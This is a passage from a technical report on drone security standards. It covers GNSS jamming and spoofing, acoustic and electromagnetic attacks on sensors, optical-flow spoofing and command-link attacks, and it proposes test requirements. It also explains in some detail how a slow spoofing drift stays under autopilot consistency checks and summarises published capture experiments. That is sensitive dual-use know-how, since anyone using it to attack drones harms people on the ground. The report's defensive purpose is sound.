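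The taxonomy is less useful for setting the rest of the requirement. It excludes conventional cyber attacks, which other lists cover, and doesn't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. It also deals mainly with model errors, and a single error may not endanger a drone. For example, the model might misread only three of 40 successive frames that show the sheet. The entry therefore needs to specify a hazard at the level of the whole drone, along with the size of the sheet and the height from which the drone sees it.

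Vassilev and colleagues explain that a physical pattern has to survive a range of conditions, including changes in distance, angle and lighting and the limitations of the camera. A test should vary all of these. It should also use the version of the model that flies on the drone, which may have been quantized, meaning that its numbers are stored less precisely so that it fits on the drone's small computer. Vassilev (2024), in *Lessons Learned from the NIST Automated Vehicle Program*, warns that a quantized model inherits the original's vulnerabilities and acquires new ones.

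The third list is from the think tank RAND. *How to Analyze the Cyber Threat from Drones* (Best, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks with STRIDE, a scheme from software development whose initials stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The report also uses the "kill chain", which divides an attack into seven stages from reconnaissance to the final action, and separates attacks on drones from attacks that use a drone against something else.

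This helps a committee find threats it has overlooked. It is less useful for writing requirements, partly because some stages of the kill chain have no clear counterpart in an attack on a sensor. For example, a GNSS spoofer does not need to install anything on the drone. The most useful part for a standard is a table of known attacks that lists the access point and equipment for each. The RAND team did not assess how likely the attacks were or which should take priority.

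### How lists go wrong

A class can be too broad to test. In the RAND table, "spoofing" includes both false GPS signals and attacks through a drone's Wi-Fi. Encrypting the Wi-Fi link may stop some of the Wi-Fi attacks, but it does nothing against false GPS signals. No single test could cover A58's even broader hardware spoofing entry, which ranges from fake Remote ID messages (the broadcasts drones use to identify themselves) to sound that shakes a motion sensor.

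A class can also be too narrow. The RAND table has eight rows for GPS spoofing, one for each incident, demonstration or paper. Separate rows are reasonable in a record of events, but turning each one into a requirement would produce eight tests of much the same weakness.

Narrow classes also go out of date quickly. If a standard required drones to withstand the pattern from one paper, a manufacturer could train its model on that pattern and pass, while a slightly different pattern might still fool it. Vassilev and colleagues describe defences that looked strong until somebody tried a better attack. In one study, researchers defeated 13 of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A class that covers any printed pattern up to a stated size will last longer.

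Sorting attacks by technique can produce conflicting requirements when several techniques lead to the same hazard. Jamming the command link, flooding it and crashing the program that handles it can all cut a drone off from its operator. If separate groups write those three entries, the drone might have to return home after one attack and land after another, even though it may be unable to tell which has happened. It is better to define the hazard and outcome for a lost link once, then give each technique its own budget and test under that entry.

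The literature describes so many techniques that they have to be grouped this way. Montaruli and colleagues merged different names for the same threat and still had 69 threats, which they put into nine categories. The surveys they reviewed overlapped little, with only 155 repeats among 2,533 citations. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, add that earlier surveys often fail to match particular attacks with countermeasures. Without that match, it is hard to see which attacks one test could cover.

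### From "resist spoofing" to a complete entry

The rule sketched earlier, with its 30-metre limit, is much better than "resist spoofing", but it tests only one rate of drift, half a metre per second for ten minutes. A manufacturer could tune its drone to catch that rate and miss a slower one. A drift of 0.1 metres per second would still carry the drone 60 metres off course in ten minutes. The drone would stay within the limit for the whole attack only if the drift were 0.05 metres per second or less.

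The entry below covers every rate up to the limit. It is for a delivery drone flying over houses, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry point | GNSS antenna |
| Mechanism | False signals that produce a plausible but wrong position, whether the attacker generates them or rebroadcasts genuine ones |
| Aim | To move the drone off its route unnoticed |
| Access | No physical or network access to the drone |
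| Knowledge | The route, the drone's design and its defences |
| Equipment and signal strength | One transmitter; false signals up to ten times as strong as genuine ones at the drone's antenna; the attacker may also jam the command link |
| Drift and time | Any direction, at up to 0.5 metres per second, for up to ten minutes |
| Flight phase | Cruise, after the drone has established a genuine position |
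| Hazard | The drone strays more than 30 metres from its planned route or diversion route, or lands outside a prepared site |
| Required outcome | Degraded mode: reach a prepared site up to 1 kilometre away without GNSS; finishing the delivery also passes |
| Probability limit | At most 1 in 100 for every attack within the budget |
| False alarms | At most one diversion per 1,000 flights without an attack |
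| After the attack | The same hazard limit applies for five minutes after the false signals stop |

The mechanism field lists two kinds of signal because a defence may stop only one of them. ASSURE explains that an attacker who generates false signals must know the codes and data in the genuine ones, whereas an attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals does not. Encrypted codes could therefore stop the first attacker but not the second. Both kinds of signal enter through the same antenna and cause the same hazard, so they can share an entry as long as the laboratory tests both.

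The limit of 1 in 100 applies only to flights under attack, and to the worst attack within the budget. It would be alarmingly high as an accident rate for all flights.

A designer can work out much of what a defence must do from the entry, although it does not prescribe one. At the fastest drift, a drone that follows the false position will be 30 metres off course after one minute. If it detects the attack after 40 seconds, it is already 20 metres off, which leaves 10 metres for the errors of its backup navigation unless it can recognise where it is and correct the offset. Flying 1 kilometre at 10 metres per second then takes 100 seconds, which is far too long for an inertial unit alone, so the drone will need something else, such as a camera that tracks the ground.

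Other flight phases need their own entries, though most of the fields can stay the same. At start-up, the drone could pass by refusing to take off. Landing is much harder. If the drone has to touch down within 2 metres of its target, a drift of half a metre per second uses up that margin in four seconds. The manufacturer would probably have to guide the landing by camera, and the drone would then also have to pass the test in the entry for deceptive patterns.

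## Attacks on satellite navigation and motion sensors

The example entry limits the false drift to half a metre per second. To judge whether that limit is high enough, a committee needs to know how fast a false signal can pull a drone off course before the autopilot rejects the signal, and how far the drone can then fly without satellite navigation. Published experiments partly answer both questions, and also show that an attacker may be able to steer a drone by falsifying the readings of its motion sensors, which many defences against spoofing rely on.

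### Why GNSS signals are easy to drown or imitate

Navigation satellites transmit from about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals reach a drone weaker than the receiver's own background noise. The receiver can find them only because it stores a copy of the code that each satellite repeats. It shifts this copy in time until it matches the incoming signal, and the delay gives the distance to the satellite. An error of 100 nanoseconds in the delay changes the calculated distance by 30 metres. A small transmitter nearby can easily produce a stronger signal at the drone than all the satellites.

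The codes in civil satellite navigation signals are public, so anyone can imitate them. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can now generate false signals with free software and inexpensive radios. The attacker needs no physical or network access to the drone and only has to be within radio range.

The example entry covered slow drift, but a standard also needs entries for the two easier attacks in this table.

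| Class | What the attacker needs | What the drone's receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of signal | A transmitter that produces noise | Stops reporting a position |
| Crude false position | A signal generator, but little knowledge of where the drone is | Loses the genuine signals, then may report a position far from the last one |
| Gradual capture | False signals matched to the genuine ones at the drone's antenna, and continuous tracking of the drone | Reports an unbroken series of positions that slowly moves away from the true one |

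### Loss of signal

Jamming has brought down drones outside the laboratory. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) cites a drone show in Hong Kong where jamming caused 46 drones to crash.

A drone that loses GNSS can continue for a while on its inertial unit, and simple arithmetic shows for how long. Suppose the accelerometer has a constant error, or bias, of b that the filter has not corrected. After t seconds the velocity is wrong by bt and the position by

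error ≈ ½bt²

A bias of 0.05 m/s², about half a percent of gravity, gives a position error of 22.5 metres after 30 seconds and 90 metres after 60. In the example entry, which has a 100-second flight to a prepared site, the error would pass the 30-metre limit after about 35 seconds and reach 250 metres by the end.

A better accelerometer helps only to a limited extent. For the position error to stay within 30 metres for 100 seconds, the accelerometer's bias would have to be below 0.006 m/s². But if the autopilot's tilt estimate is off by just 0.035 degrees, gravity alone produces a false horizontal acceleration of that size. The drone therefore needs another source of position or velocity data.

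ASSURE's *GPS & ADS-B Risks for UAS*, a project for the FAA that also studied false aircraft broadcasts, examined three candidates: signals from mobile phone masts, cameras that track the ground (optical flow), and the Earth's magnetic field. Using flight tests and simulations, the team found all three promising but concluded that standards bodies had not fully vetted or mandated any of them.

Optical flow would help greatly in the example. It measures velocity, so a constant error of 0.1 metres per second adds up to only 10 metres after 100 seconds. But it works poorly in the dark or over water, where the camera image has few features to track. Navigation by phone signals requires coverage along the route, and magnetic navigation requires a good map of the local field. A manufacturer that relies on any of these methods should have to state the conditions in which the method works, and the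 laboratory should test near the limits of those conditions.

An antenna that is less sensitive to signals from below can shorten the range of a jammer on the ground. It is a useful addition to a backup but doesn't replace one, because drones tilt as they fly and an attacker can place the jammer on a hill, a tall building or another drone.

### Crude false positions

A cheap signal generator usually can't align its signals with the genuine ones reaching a moving drone. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) tests such unaligned spoofing on a DJI Mavic 2 Pro, a popular commercial drone. The drone resisted, although attacks in earlier research had succeeded against DJI models, and the paper suggests that the manufacturer had added countermeasures in a firmware update.

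That is encouraging, but a buyer can't tell from the result what the countermeasure was or whether the next update will keep it. The result also covers only this class of attack. A drone that rejects a crude false position may still have lost the genuine signals, in which case it must also pass the loss-of-signal test. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, thought a low-cost off-the-shelf simulator would be enough to confuse and disrupt a commercial drone's navigation, even though it could not take over the receiver smoothly.

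A test can also be too short. By default, PX4 resets to the satellite position only after rejecting it for some time, and a one-minute test might end before then. A laboratory should keep transmitting the false signal until well after any such timeout, and confirm that the drone has not adopted the false position.

### Why gradual drift can pass the filter's check

The autopilot's main protection against a sudden false position is a consistency check. The filter compares each satellite measurement with its own prediction and rejects the measurement if they differ too much. How much is too much depends on how uncertain both are. In one dimension, using P and R for the variances of the prediction and the measurement, the filter calculates

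s = (measurement − prediction)² / (P + R)

and rejects the measurement if s exceeds g², where g is the allowed number of standard deviations. PX4 uses the ratio s/g², which it calls the test ratio, and rejects measurements when this is above 1.

Suppose the errors in the satellite fix and the prediction have standard deviations of 1 metre and a third of a metre. Then the filter moves its estimate by a tenth of each innovation (K = 0.1), and the innovation has a standard deviation of about 1.05 metres. If g is 5, the filter rejects any fix more than 5.3 metres from the prediction.

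Now let the attacker move the reported position by a small distance d between one fix and the next. The innovation grows until each correction moves the estimate by d as well, so it settles at

innovation = d / K

At ten fixes a second, a drift of 0.5 metres per second means d = 0.05 metres, and the innovation settles at 0.5 metres, less than a tenth of what the filter allows. The attacker could move the estimate at about 5 metres per second before this simplified filter began rejecting fixes. A real filter also estimates velocity and sensor biases, so its limit has to be measured in tests.

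*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) describes such a test on PX4 in a flight simulator. PX4 received satellite positions that moved steadily away from the true ones. After 35 seconds, its estimate was wrong by about 0.00035 degrees, or 39 metres, and the test ratio had stayed below 1 throughout. The estimate had therefore drifted at slightly more than 1 metre per second, about twice the limit in the example entry. A limit of half a metre per second would exclude an attack that the standard check in a widely used autopilot can miss, at least in simulation. The limit should be higher, and the laboratory should also find the rate at which each drone begins to reject the signal.

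Han and Kim (2026), in *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, call satellite spoofing "trivially detectable" by modern autopilots and say that attempts to hijack a drone this way fail because they trigger alarms and failsafes. But they describe an inconsistency between abrupt shifts in GPS position and the inertial measurements, so their argument holds for crude false positions and is much weaker for the drift that Jung and colleagues used.

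#### Adding up small discrepancies

The check treats each fix separately, so an obvious improvement is to keep a running total. Muniraj and Farhood (2017), in *A Framework for Detection of Sensor Attacks on Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tuned several detectors on 3,264 simulated cases, and retuned them after flight tests with a small fixed-wing drone. The simulated attacks were fixed offsets of 3 to 15 metres and drifts of about 0.3 to 2.5 metres per second. One of the detectors, known as CUSUM (for cumulative sum), updates its total after each fix:

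new total = max(0, old total + s − ν)

It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The allowance ν stops ordinary noise from building up into false alarms.

In the one-dimensional example, s averages 1 when there is no attack. The drift of 0.5 metres per second raises this average to about 1.23, so with an allowance of 1.1 the total would climb until the alarm sounds. A drift of 0.1 metres per second moves a drone 60 metres in ten minutes but raises the average only to about 1.01. An allowance low enough to detect this drift would also cause frequent false alarms.

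Squaring the innovation also discards its direction. Adding up the signed differences instead would detect a steady eastward push sooner. However, satellite errors that no attacker caused also tend to keep the same direction for minutes at a time, for example when buildings reflect the signals, which limits this improvement too.

Muniraj and Farhood also compared the drone's direction of travel with its planned path, using sensors that they assumed an attacker could not reach. In their simulations, turbulence and sensor noise kept the difference within about 5 degrees, and the false positions pushed it well beyond that. The slow drift in the example might stay within that range, because moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second while flying forward at 10 metres per second changes a drone's direction by only about 3 degrees.

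### How much control an attacker gains

In June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, Shepard and colleagues from the University of Texas tested gradual capture on a real drone at White Sands Missile Range. The target was a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone of about 10 pounds, representative of those police use. It hovered 60 feet above the ground, about 620 metres from the transmitter. The false signals lined up with the genuine ones to within metres and were only slightly stronger, so the receiver switched to them without a break. When the false position started to move, the autopilot flew the drone the opposite way.

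The Hornet Mini's autopilot relied on its altimeter for height and ignored GPS height, but it still used the vertical velocity from GPS. The team forced the drone downward in the last three demonstrations by falsifying that velocity. Anyone reviewing a manufacturer's sensor cross-checks should therefore ask about every quantity the GPS receiver supplies, including velocity and time.

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) published a fuller analysis in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*. They distinguished overt attacks from covert ones, in which the attacker tries to avoid detection by both the receiver and the filter. They tested how well a receiver's signal tracking resists covert capture and simulated how a captured drone and its attacker would respond to each other. In their field test they captured a rotorcraft and achieved rudimentary control, but the navigation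 errors became unrecoverable and the aircraft crashed.

An attacker who captures a drone breaks its autopilot's feedback loop and has to take the loop's place. According to Shepard and colleagues, this requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres in real time and predicting how its autopilot will react. They found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to control it precisely. The attacker budget should therefore be smaller for crashing a drone than for stealing its cargo, and a standard that considered only hijacking would protect people on the ground too little.

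It is less clear what the White Sands test showed about drones on sale in 2012. Shepard and colleagues wrote that the Hornet Mini was in its "as sold" configuration. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the result as the takeover of an "unprotected" drone "in ideal conditions". Both descriptions can be true if the drone was sold without protection against spoofing, but neither shows how a protected drone, or an attacker in worse conditions, would have fared. A test report should list the conditions and the drone's settings, which should be the ones customers fly with.

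The best evidence on newer drones is *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2022). The researchers built a generator that can change the false signals in real time, even from a joystick, and tested it on popular DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber. They concluded that these drones remained vulnerable, but that complete control required careful adjustment of the signals from moment to moment. This fits the Mavic result, since a drone can resist a signal generator that doesn't respond to its movements and still follow one that does. An attack on a drone two miles into a delivery would be harder, because a chamber has no wind and the attacker can see exactly where the drone is.

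### False positions in learned navigation and swarms

A position error of a few metres seldom matters to a drone flying alone over a field, but it can matter much more if other decisions depend on the position.

Jung and colleagues studied a drone navigation system trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A single neural network chose the drone's speed and turn based on a depth image of the surroundings and the distance and direction to the destination. Because the same network handled navigation and obstacle avoidance, a false position could change how the drone avoided obstacles even when the depth image was correct.

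In the simulation, an obstacle stood 100 metres ahead of the drone and the destination was at 150 metres. The researchers shifted the drone's estimated position by 0.1 metres every tenth of a second, a rate based on their PX4 test. The drone hit the obstacle both when the destination was directly behind the obstacle and when it was 30 metres to one side. Without the attack, the drone avoided the obstacle. An attacker would have to track the drone's true position but would not need to know how the network worked.

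The paper reports individual flights but no success rate. The researchers tested PX4 and the learned system separately, so nobody yet knows whether the collision would happen with both running together. The result is still a good reason to ask whether a drone's obstacle avoidance can override its route. A separate check that stops the drone when something is close ahead would not depend on the satellite position.

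Yao and colleagues simulated attacks on drone swarms, whose members exchange positions and adjust to one another. The attacker spoofs the GPS of just one drone, shifting its apparent position by 5 or 10 metres. That drone moves aside, and a neighbour whose own GPS signal is sound follows to keep the formation and hits an obstacle or another drone.

They wrote a program to search for spoofing that causes such collisions and ran it on 100 simulated missions for each combination of swarm size, spoofing distance and control algorithm. With one well-known algorithm, the program found a way to cause a collision in 28% of missions with five drones and 5 metres of spoofing, and in 94% with 15 drones and 10 metres. With another algorithm, the success rate ranged from 61% to 100%. Causing a collision took an average of 1.15 seconds of spoofing with the second algorithm, compared with 8 seconds with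 the first.

These percentages are the share of missions in which a good search finds a successful attack, not the chance that an arbitrary attack works. An earlier version of the program found collisions in 49% of missions with five drones and 10 metres of spoofing, while random search found them in 8%. A laboratory that picked its attacks at random would therefore have judged most of the vulnerable missions safe.

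These results come from a simulator, with an attacker who knew the swarm's route and algorithm. But the example entry's limit of 30 metres would not protect a swarm, because every drone could stay within it and still collide. An entry for swarms should limit how close the drones may come to one another and to obstacles while an attacker spoofs any one of them.

### What the defences against spoofing can and cannot do

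Signal authentication lets a receiver check that a message came from a real satellite. Galileo, the European system, adds such a check to its navigation messages. This stops an attacker from inventing messages but not from altering their timing. Tibaldo and colleagues cite researchers who got past Galileo's check by selectively delaying the signals. Authenticating the code itself would make this harder. The GPS proposals that Shepard and colleagues reviewed in 2012 would have allowed up to five minutes between checks of each signal, long enough for a drift of half a metre per second to move a drone 150 metres. A standard that accepts authentication as a defence should specify the longest permitted time between checks.

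Receivers can also check the signal for signs of tampering. A power meter can detect a transmitter that is much stronger than the satellites, but it typically misses one that is only slightly stronger. At that strength, the genuine signal still distorts the match between the received code and the receiver's copy. This distortion can be a sign of tampering, but reflections from buildings cause similar distortions, and a moving drone constantly encounters new reflections.

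Antenna methods are harder to fool. A receiver with several antennas can measure the direction signals come from. Genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, while fake ones from a single transmitter all come from one direction. The extra antennas add weight and cost. Comparing the positions from two receivers is cheaper, but a small drone can't place them far enough apart for the difference to clearly exceed normal errors.

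Tibaldo and colleagues showed how an attacker with more equipment could beat several of these checks. Their attack uses at least four synchronised transmitters, carried by drones and each lined up with the satellite it imitates. Every receiver in the area then calculates consistent false positions, whether or not it moves. In a test of a prototype, two real receivers about 10 metres apart both reported false positions, but the distance between those positions was correct to within 0.97 metres on average. An array of receivers can still detect the attack by collecting statistics on small errors, but this takes time and costs more.

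The example entry allows the attacker one transmitter, which excludes this attack. That limit is reasonable for parcel deliveries, because few people would fly four precisely positioned drones carrying transmitters to divert one parcel. It would be harder to justify for a large fleet, since the same four transmitters can mislead every drone in the area.

Comparing satellite data with inertial data requires almost nothing extra, because every drone already has both. The comparison works best if the drone makes a sudden move that the attacker cannot predict. An attacker with a single transmitter then has to track the drone closely and update the signal immediately. The comparison is weaker over longer periods because the inertial unit's error grows according to the ½bt² formula. A camera or phone signals can cover those periods.

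#### Recovering during the attack

Detecting a false satellite signal doesn't give the drone a position, so some researchers try to recover the genuine signal while the false one is present. *SemperFi*, by Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, describes a single-antenna receiver that does this with the help of the drone's own filter. ASSURE tested a different method, Eichelberger's collective detection, in simulation and reported that it could separate true signals from false ones and recover the true ones. Both approaches should help drones too small for several antennas. But an attacker who adds enough noise can bury the genuine signals, leaving nothing to recover.

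SHIELD, from Florida International University, is a more general recovery system. It monitors the whole drone, including battery use and processor temperature, then uses machine learning to identify the type of attack and choose a matching response. Aerospace Testing International reported in October 2025 that SHIELD identified attacks in 0.21 seconds on average and restored normal flight in 0.36 seconds. Rahman, the lead researcher, says drones that only detect an attack often abandon the mission.

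Those times come from laboratory simulations and may not hold for a slow GNSS drift. A receiver does the same work whether it accepts false or genuine signals, so battery and processor data may not reveal the attack. If a manufacturer offers a defence like SHIELD, the laboratory should measure its performance separately for each attack class, because an average could hide a class that the system misses.

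### Sound and motion sensors

Many of these defences treat the inertial unit as trustworthy. Muniraj and Farhood assumed that attackers could not compromise it if it was reasonably protected from electromagnetic interference. Research on acoustic attacks gives reason to doubt that assumption.

The gyroscopes and accelerometers in small drones contain microscopic moving parts. Sound at the right pitch makes these parts resonate, and the electronics may register the vibration as real motion. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son et al., 2015) tested 15 models of gyroscope and found that seven resonated. A drone with one of these seven models crashed when a speaker mounted on it played the sound. *WALNUT* (Trippel et al., 2017) tested 20 models of accelerometer and found that sound could bias the output of three quarters and control the output of about two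 thirds.

An attacker has to know which sensor the drone carries, which is easy to find out by buying the same drone. The attacker also has to deliver enough sound to a moving target, which is difficult at a distance. *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2023) states that other sensors unaffected by the sound, or even cheap plastic shielding, can easily mitigate the attack. A standard could therefore require shielding and a second sensor of a different model that resonates at a different pitch.

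Shielding a drone against airborne sound may not be enough if the attacker can touch it. Han and Kim describe earlier work in which researchers attached a small device to a drone and sent vibrations through its body, producing a controllable gyroscope error of 5 degrees per second in flight. The entry's access field matters here because a delivery drone that lands at strangers' homes gives people many more chances to attach something than one that returns to a fenced depot.

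#### Why false rotation is worse than false acceleration

Han and Kim compared the effects of false gyroscope readings with those of false accelerometer readings on a simulated hovering drone running PX4. They chose error sizes that would have about the same physical effect in the first second, and ran each attack 50 times.

| Measured result | Gyroscope | Accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the filter began to correct the bias | 2.46 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
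| Largest position error | 404.5 metres | 2.2 metres |
| Time to the largest error | 49 seconds | 3 seconds |

The gap arises because the filter can detect a false acceleration sooner than a false rotation. A false acceleration soon produces a velocity error, which the filter can detect by comparing the velocity with GPS. Only the gyroscope measures rotation directly, so the filter can't infer a false rotation until it has caused a tilt error and the tilt error has caused a velocity error. Meanwhile, the controller that keeps the drone level responds to the gyroscope almost immediately, turning the drone to cancel a rotation that isn't happening.

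The error also grows faster. A gyroscope bias ω produces a tilt error of ωt, which makes gravity accelerate the drone sideways at about gωt, where g is now the acceleration due to gravity. If uncorrected, the position error is about gωt³/6. For the bias of 0.06 radians per second (3.4 degrees per second) in the experiment, this error is 12 metres after 5 seconds and almost 100 metres after 10.

Han and Kim then trained a program to vary the bias so that the filter never adapted to it. In 1,200 simulated attacks starting 220 metres from a target, the program steered the drone to within 10 metres horizontally 85.1% of the time. The best of their simpler strategies did so in 20.8% of 24 attempts. The program also worked on ArduPilot without retraining. In about a fifth of the attacks on PX4, the drone's drift triggered a failsafe such as landing or returning home, but the failsafe switched off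 after 2.1 seconds on average and the attack continued. A separate anomaly detector detected 23.8% of the successful attacks in a test on ArduPilot.

They also flew seven trials with real drones, in gusts of up to 7.9 metres per second, and every drone reached a target area about 52 metres away. However, the researchers introduced the bias through the drone's software, and the attacking program used the drone's own sensor data. Nobody has yet carried out the full attack by using sound or a laser to cause the bias while tracking the drone from outside. The trials are good evidence that a drone cannot tolerate a false gyroscope reading of this size, but little evidence of how easily an attacker could cause one.

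A standard can test the sensor error and its effect on the drone's flight separately. One test would expose the drone to sound and vibration within the attacker budget and record the largest sensor error. The other would inject an error of that size in software and measure how far the drone strays. The second test is safer and easier to repeat, and it would also cover other causes of the same error, such as tampering with the sensor before assembly.

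Han and Kim excluded drones that use cameras to work out their position. Those drones may withstand attacks better because a camera can detect rotation before a position error appears. Using cameras this way may be the best defence, but it still has to be tested, and the correction has to reach the controller within a second or two.

### Electromagnetic injection and false optical flow

Replacing a vulnerable gyroscope doesn't help if the attacker corrupts the data on its way to the autopilot. Jang and colleagues directed electromagnetic interference at the connection between the inertial unit and the control board. They found that each board was susceptible at a particular frequency, whatever sensor was attached. In their tests, the attack instantly paralysed real drones. It needs much less power than a general electromagnetic pulse because it targets only that frequency.

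The practical range of the electromagnetic interference (EMI) attack is less certain. *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, a note on further tests with DJI drones and drones using the Pixhawk controller, explains that radio regulations confined the high-power equipment to a shielded chamber, which also blocked GPS. The Pixhawk drone could not hover without GPS, and the DJI drone needed at least 15 metres of height to do so. Because these limits came from the test conditions, they are weak evidence that commercial drones are safe from a distance.

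Shielding the wiring is probably the best defence, though it adds weight and any gap in it can let interference through. A second inertial unit helps only if its wiring or control board responds differently to the interference. An error check could let the autopilot discard corrupted data, but a multirotor that discards every reading can't stay upright for long. A warning to the operator would arrive too late, so the required outcome should be that the drone keeps receiving enough good data to land under control.

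Optical flow, the most useful backup when GNSS is lost, can also be spoofed. A downward-facing sensor works out the drone's velocity from how the ground appears to move. An attacker who projects a moving pattern onto the ground can make a hovering drone react as if it were drifting, so that it follows the pattern. *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (Davidson, Wu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this type of attack.

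The attacker needs access to the ground beneath the drone, and a projected pattern is easiest to see at low height and in dim light. An evening delivery to a driveway meets all these conditions. The drone can compare the apparent motion with GNSS and the inertial unit, but an attacker can remove the GNSS comparison by jamming. The drone can also ignore parts of the image that move differently from the rest, but this fails if the pattern fills most of the view. If a manufacturer uses optical flow to pass the jamming test, the laboratory should repeat that test with a moving pattern on the ground.

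### Levels of resilience as a model requirement

The Department of Homeland Security's *Resilient PNT Conformance Framework*, first issued in 2020, sorts positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) equipment into four levels by how well it keeps working under threat. Each level includes the ones below it. The framework covers PNT equipment of every kind, from ships' receivers to the clocks in power grids. The right-hand column applies the levels to a delivery drone.

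| Level | What the equipment must do | What this means for a delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recover after the threat has gone | It may have no usable position during the attack, so it could come down anywhere |
| 2 | Keep providing a solution during the threat, possibly with unknown degradation | It can keep flying but may not know how far off course it is |
| 3 | Keep the degradation within a known limit | It stays, say, within 30 metres of its route and reaches a prepared site |
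| 4 | Show no degradation | It completes the delivery as normal |

The example entry for cruise corresponds to level 3. Level 1 suits equipment that can wait, such as a survey instrument, and is nearly useless in the air. Landing within 2 metres of a target while under attack comes close to level 4, at least for that phase. A standard could therefore require different levels for different phases of a flight.

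Level 3 of the framework also requires that corrupted data from one source not corrupt another. This rule would be valuable for drones. A manufacturer that used PX4 and aimed for level 3 would have to limit how much the satellite height corrects the barometer, or switch that correction off when the satellite data looked doubtful.

The levels don't specify the attacker's capabilities, so "level 3" means little without a signal strength, a drift rate and a duration. The framework also covers only navigation equipment, not how the aircraft uses its output. A drone with an excellent receiver could still land on a road because its failsafe was badly chosen.

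Shepard and colleagues proposed requiring civil drones above 18 pounds to carry navigation systems that had passed a laboratory test against four standard attack scenarios. A system would pass if it detected each attack or was unaffected by it. Fixed scenarios are easy to repeat, but manufacturers can tune their products to them, and detecting an attack doesn't ensure that a drone can then continue or land safely. The weight limit is also odd, since it would have exempted the 10-pound drone that the team had just captured.

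The IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, took up the department's work in project P1952. Drafters of a drone standard should confirm in the IEEE's catalogue that P1952 has become an approved standard, and that its levels still match the department's, before citing it. In the meantime, they can use the four levels by writing out the required result in full, as the example entry does, and adding the limits on the attacker that the levels leave out.

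## Attacks on command links, traffic broadcasts and software

A drone acts on messages as well as measurements: commands from its operator, position reports from other aircraft, routes from a traffic service and updates from its manufacturer. Cryptography can show who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it, but it can't make a jammed message arrive, and a genuine sender may be mistaken or under an attacker's control. Ordinary cybersecurity standards such as ISO 27001 therefore help more against these attacks than against GNSS spoofing, but how much depends on the class of attack.

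| Attack class | What ordinary standards already handle | What a drone standard has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Command link | Secret keys, encryption and checks on who sent a command | Jamming, and what the drone does after losing the link |
| Broadcasts from other aircraft | Almost nothing, because the drone shares no key with the aircraft it hears | Limits on what false or missing aircraft can make the drone do |
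| Traffic-management services | Break-ins at the provider | Limits on what the drone accepts from a provider that an attacker controls |
| Software and suppliers | Most of it, including signed updates and lists of components | Safe flight after a bad update has passed every check |

### Loss, replay and takeover of the command link

Small drones typically receive commands in unlicensed radio bands that they share with Wi-Fi, though flights beyond visual line of sight may use mobile phone networks instead. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a moderate-power jammer can cut such a link completely, and that modest interference has forced commercial drones into their failsafe modes in real-world demonstrations. Some jammers transmit only when they detect traffic on the link, which makes them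 harder to notice.

In a takeover, the attacker gets the drone to accept false commands. Sharifi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Rodday and others on a drone whose Wi-Fi link used WEP, an old encryption scheme that is easy to break. The researchers got between the operator and the drone and could inject their own commands. A data sheet that describes a drone's link as "encrypted" is therefore weak evidence that the drone would resist a takeover.

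Authentication is the main defence. The operator's equipment computes a short code from each command and a secret key, and the drone repeats the calculation and rejects any command whose code doesn't match. An attacker without the key has to guess. If the code has n bits and the attacker makes N guesses, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᴺ

At 100 guesses a second, an attacker can make 60,000 guesses in ten minutes. The chance of success is about 60% against a 16-bit code and about 1 in 72,000 against a 32-bit code. A standard can therefore base the code length on the attacker budget, or require the drone to stop listening after a certain number of wrong codes. But an attacker could then cut the link by deliberately sending wrong codes, so a longer code is better.

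Encryption hides the contents of messages, which is useful because an attacker who can watch an unencrypted video feed may learn exactly where the drone is. But with some kinds of encryption, an attacker can alter a message without being able to read it, so a standard should require authentication separately.

Authentication alone does not stop replay. An attacker can record a genuine command to land and transmit it again during the next day's flight. The authentication code is still correct because the command hasn't changed. If the operator's equipment numbers each command, the drone can refuse any number it has already received. But an attacker who jams a command while recording it can still deliver it late, so each command also needs an expiry time. If the drone sets its clock by GNSS, the laboratory should check whether a spoofer can make an expired command valid again.

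Each drone should have its own key. If every drone of a model shares one key, an attacker can buy one drone, extract the key and command the rest. The manufacturer should also be able to replace the cryptographic algorithm, because advances in code-breaking may weaken it while the drone is still in use.

Authentication doesn't help against jamming, because a drone can't authenticate a command it never receives. Two common techniques, hopping between frequencies and spreading the signal over a wide band, make jamming harder and are light enough for small drones. But Sharifi and colleagues warn that adaptive jammers can follow the hopping pattern, and that the antenna arrays that could cancel out a jammer are too bulky. A second link in another band probably helps more, provided that one cheap transmitter can't jam both. Researchers have no standard benchmark for resistance to jamming, so a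 committee must itself specify the strength, bandwidth and timing of the interference that drones must withstand.

### How a lost-link response can help an attacker

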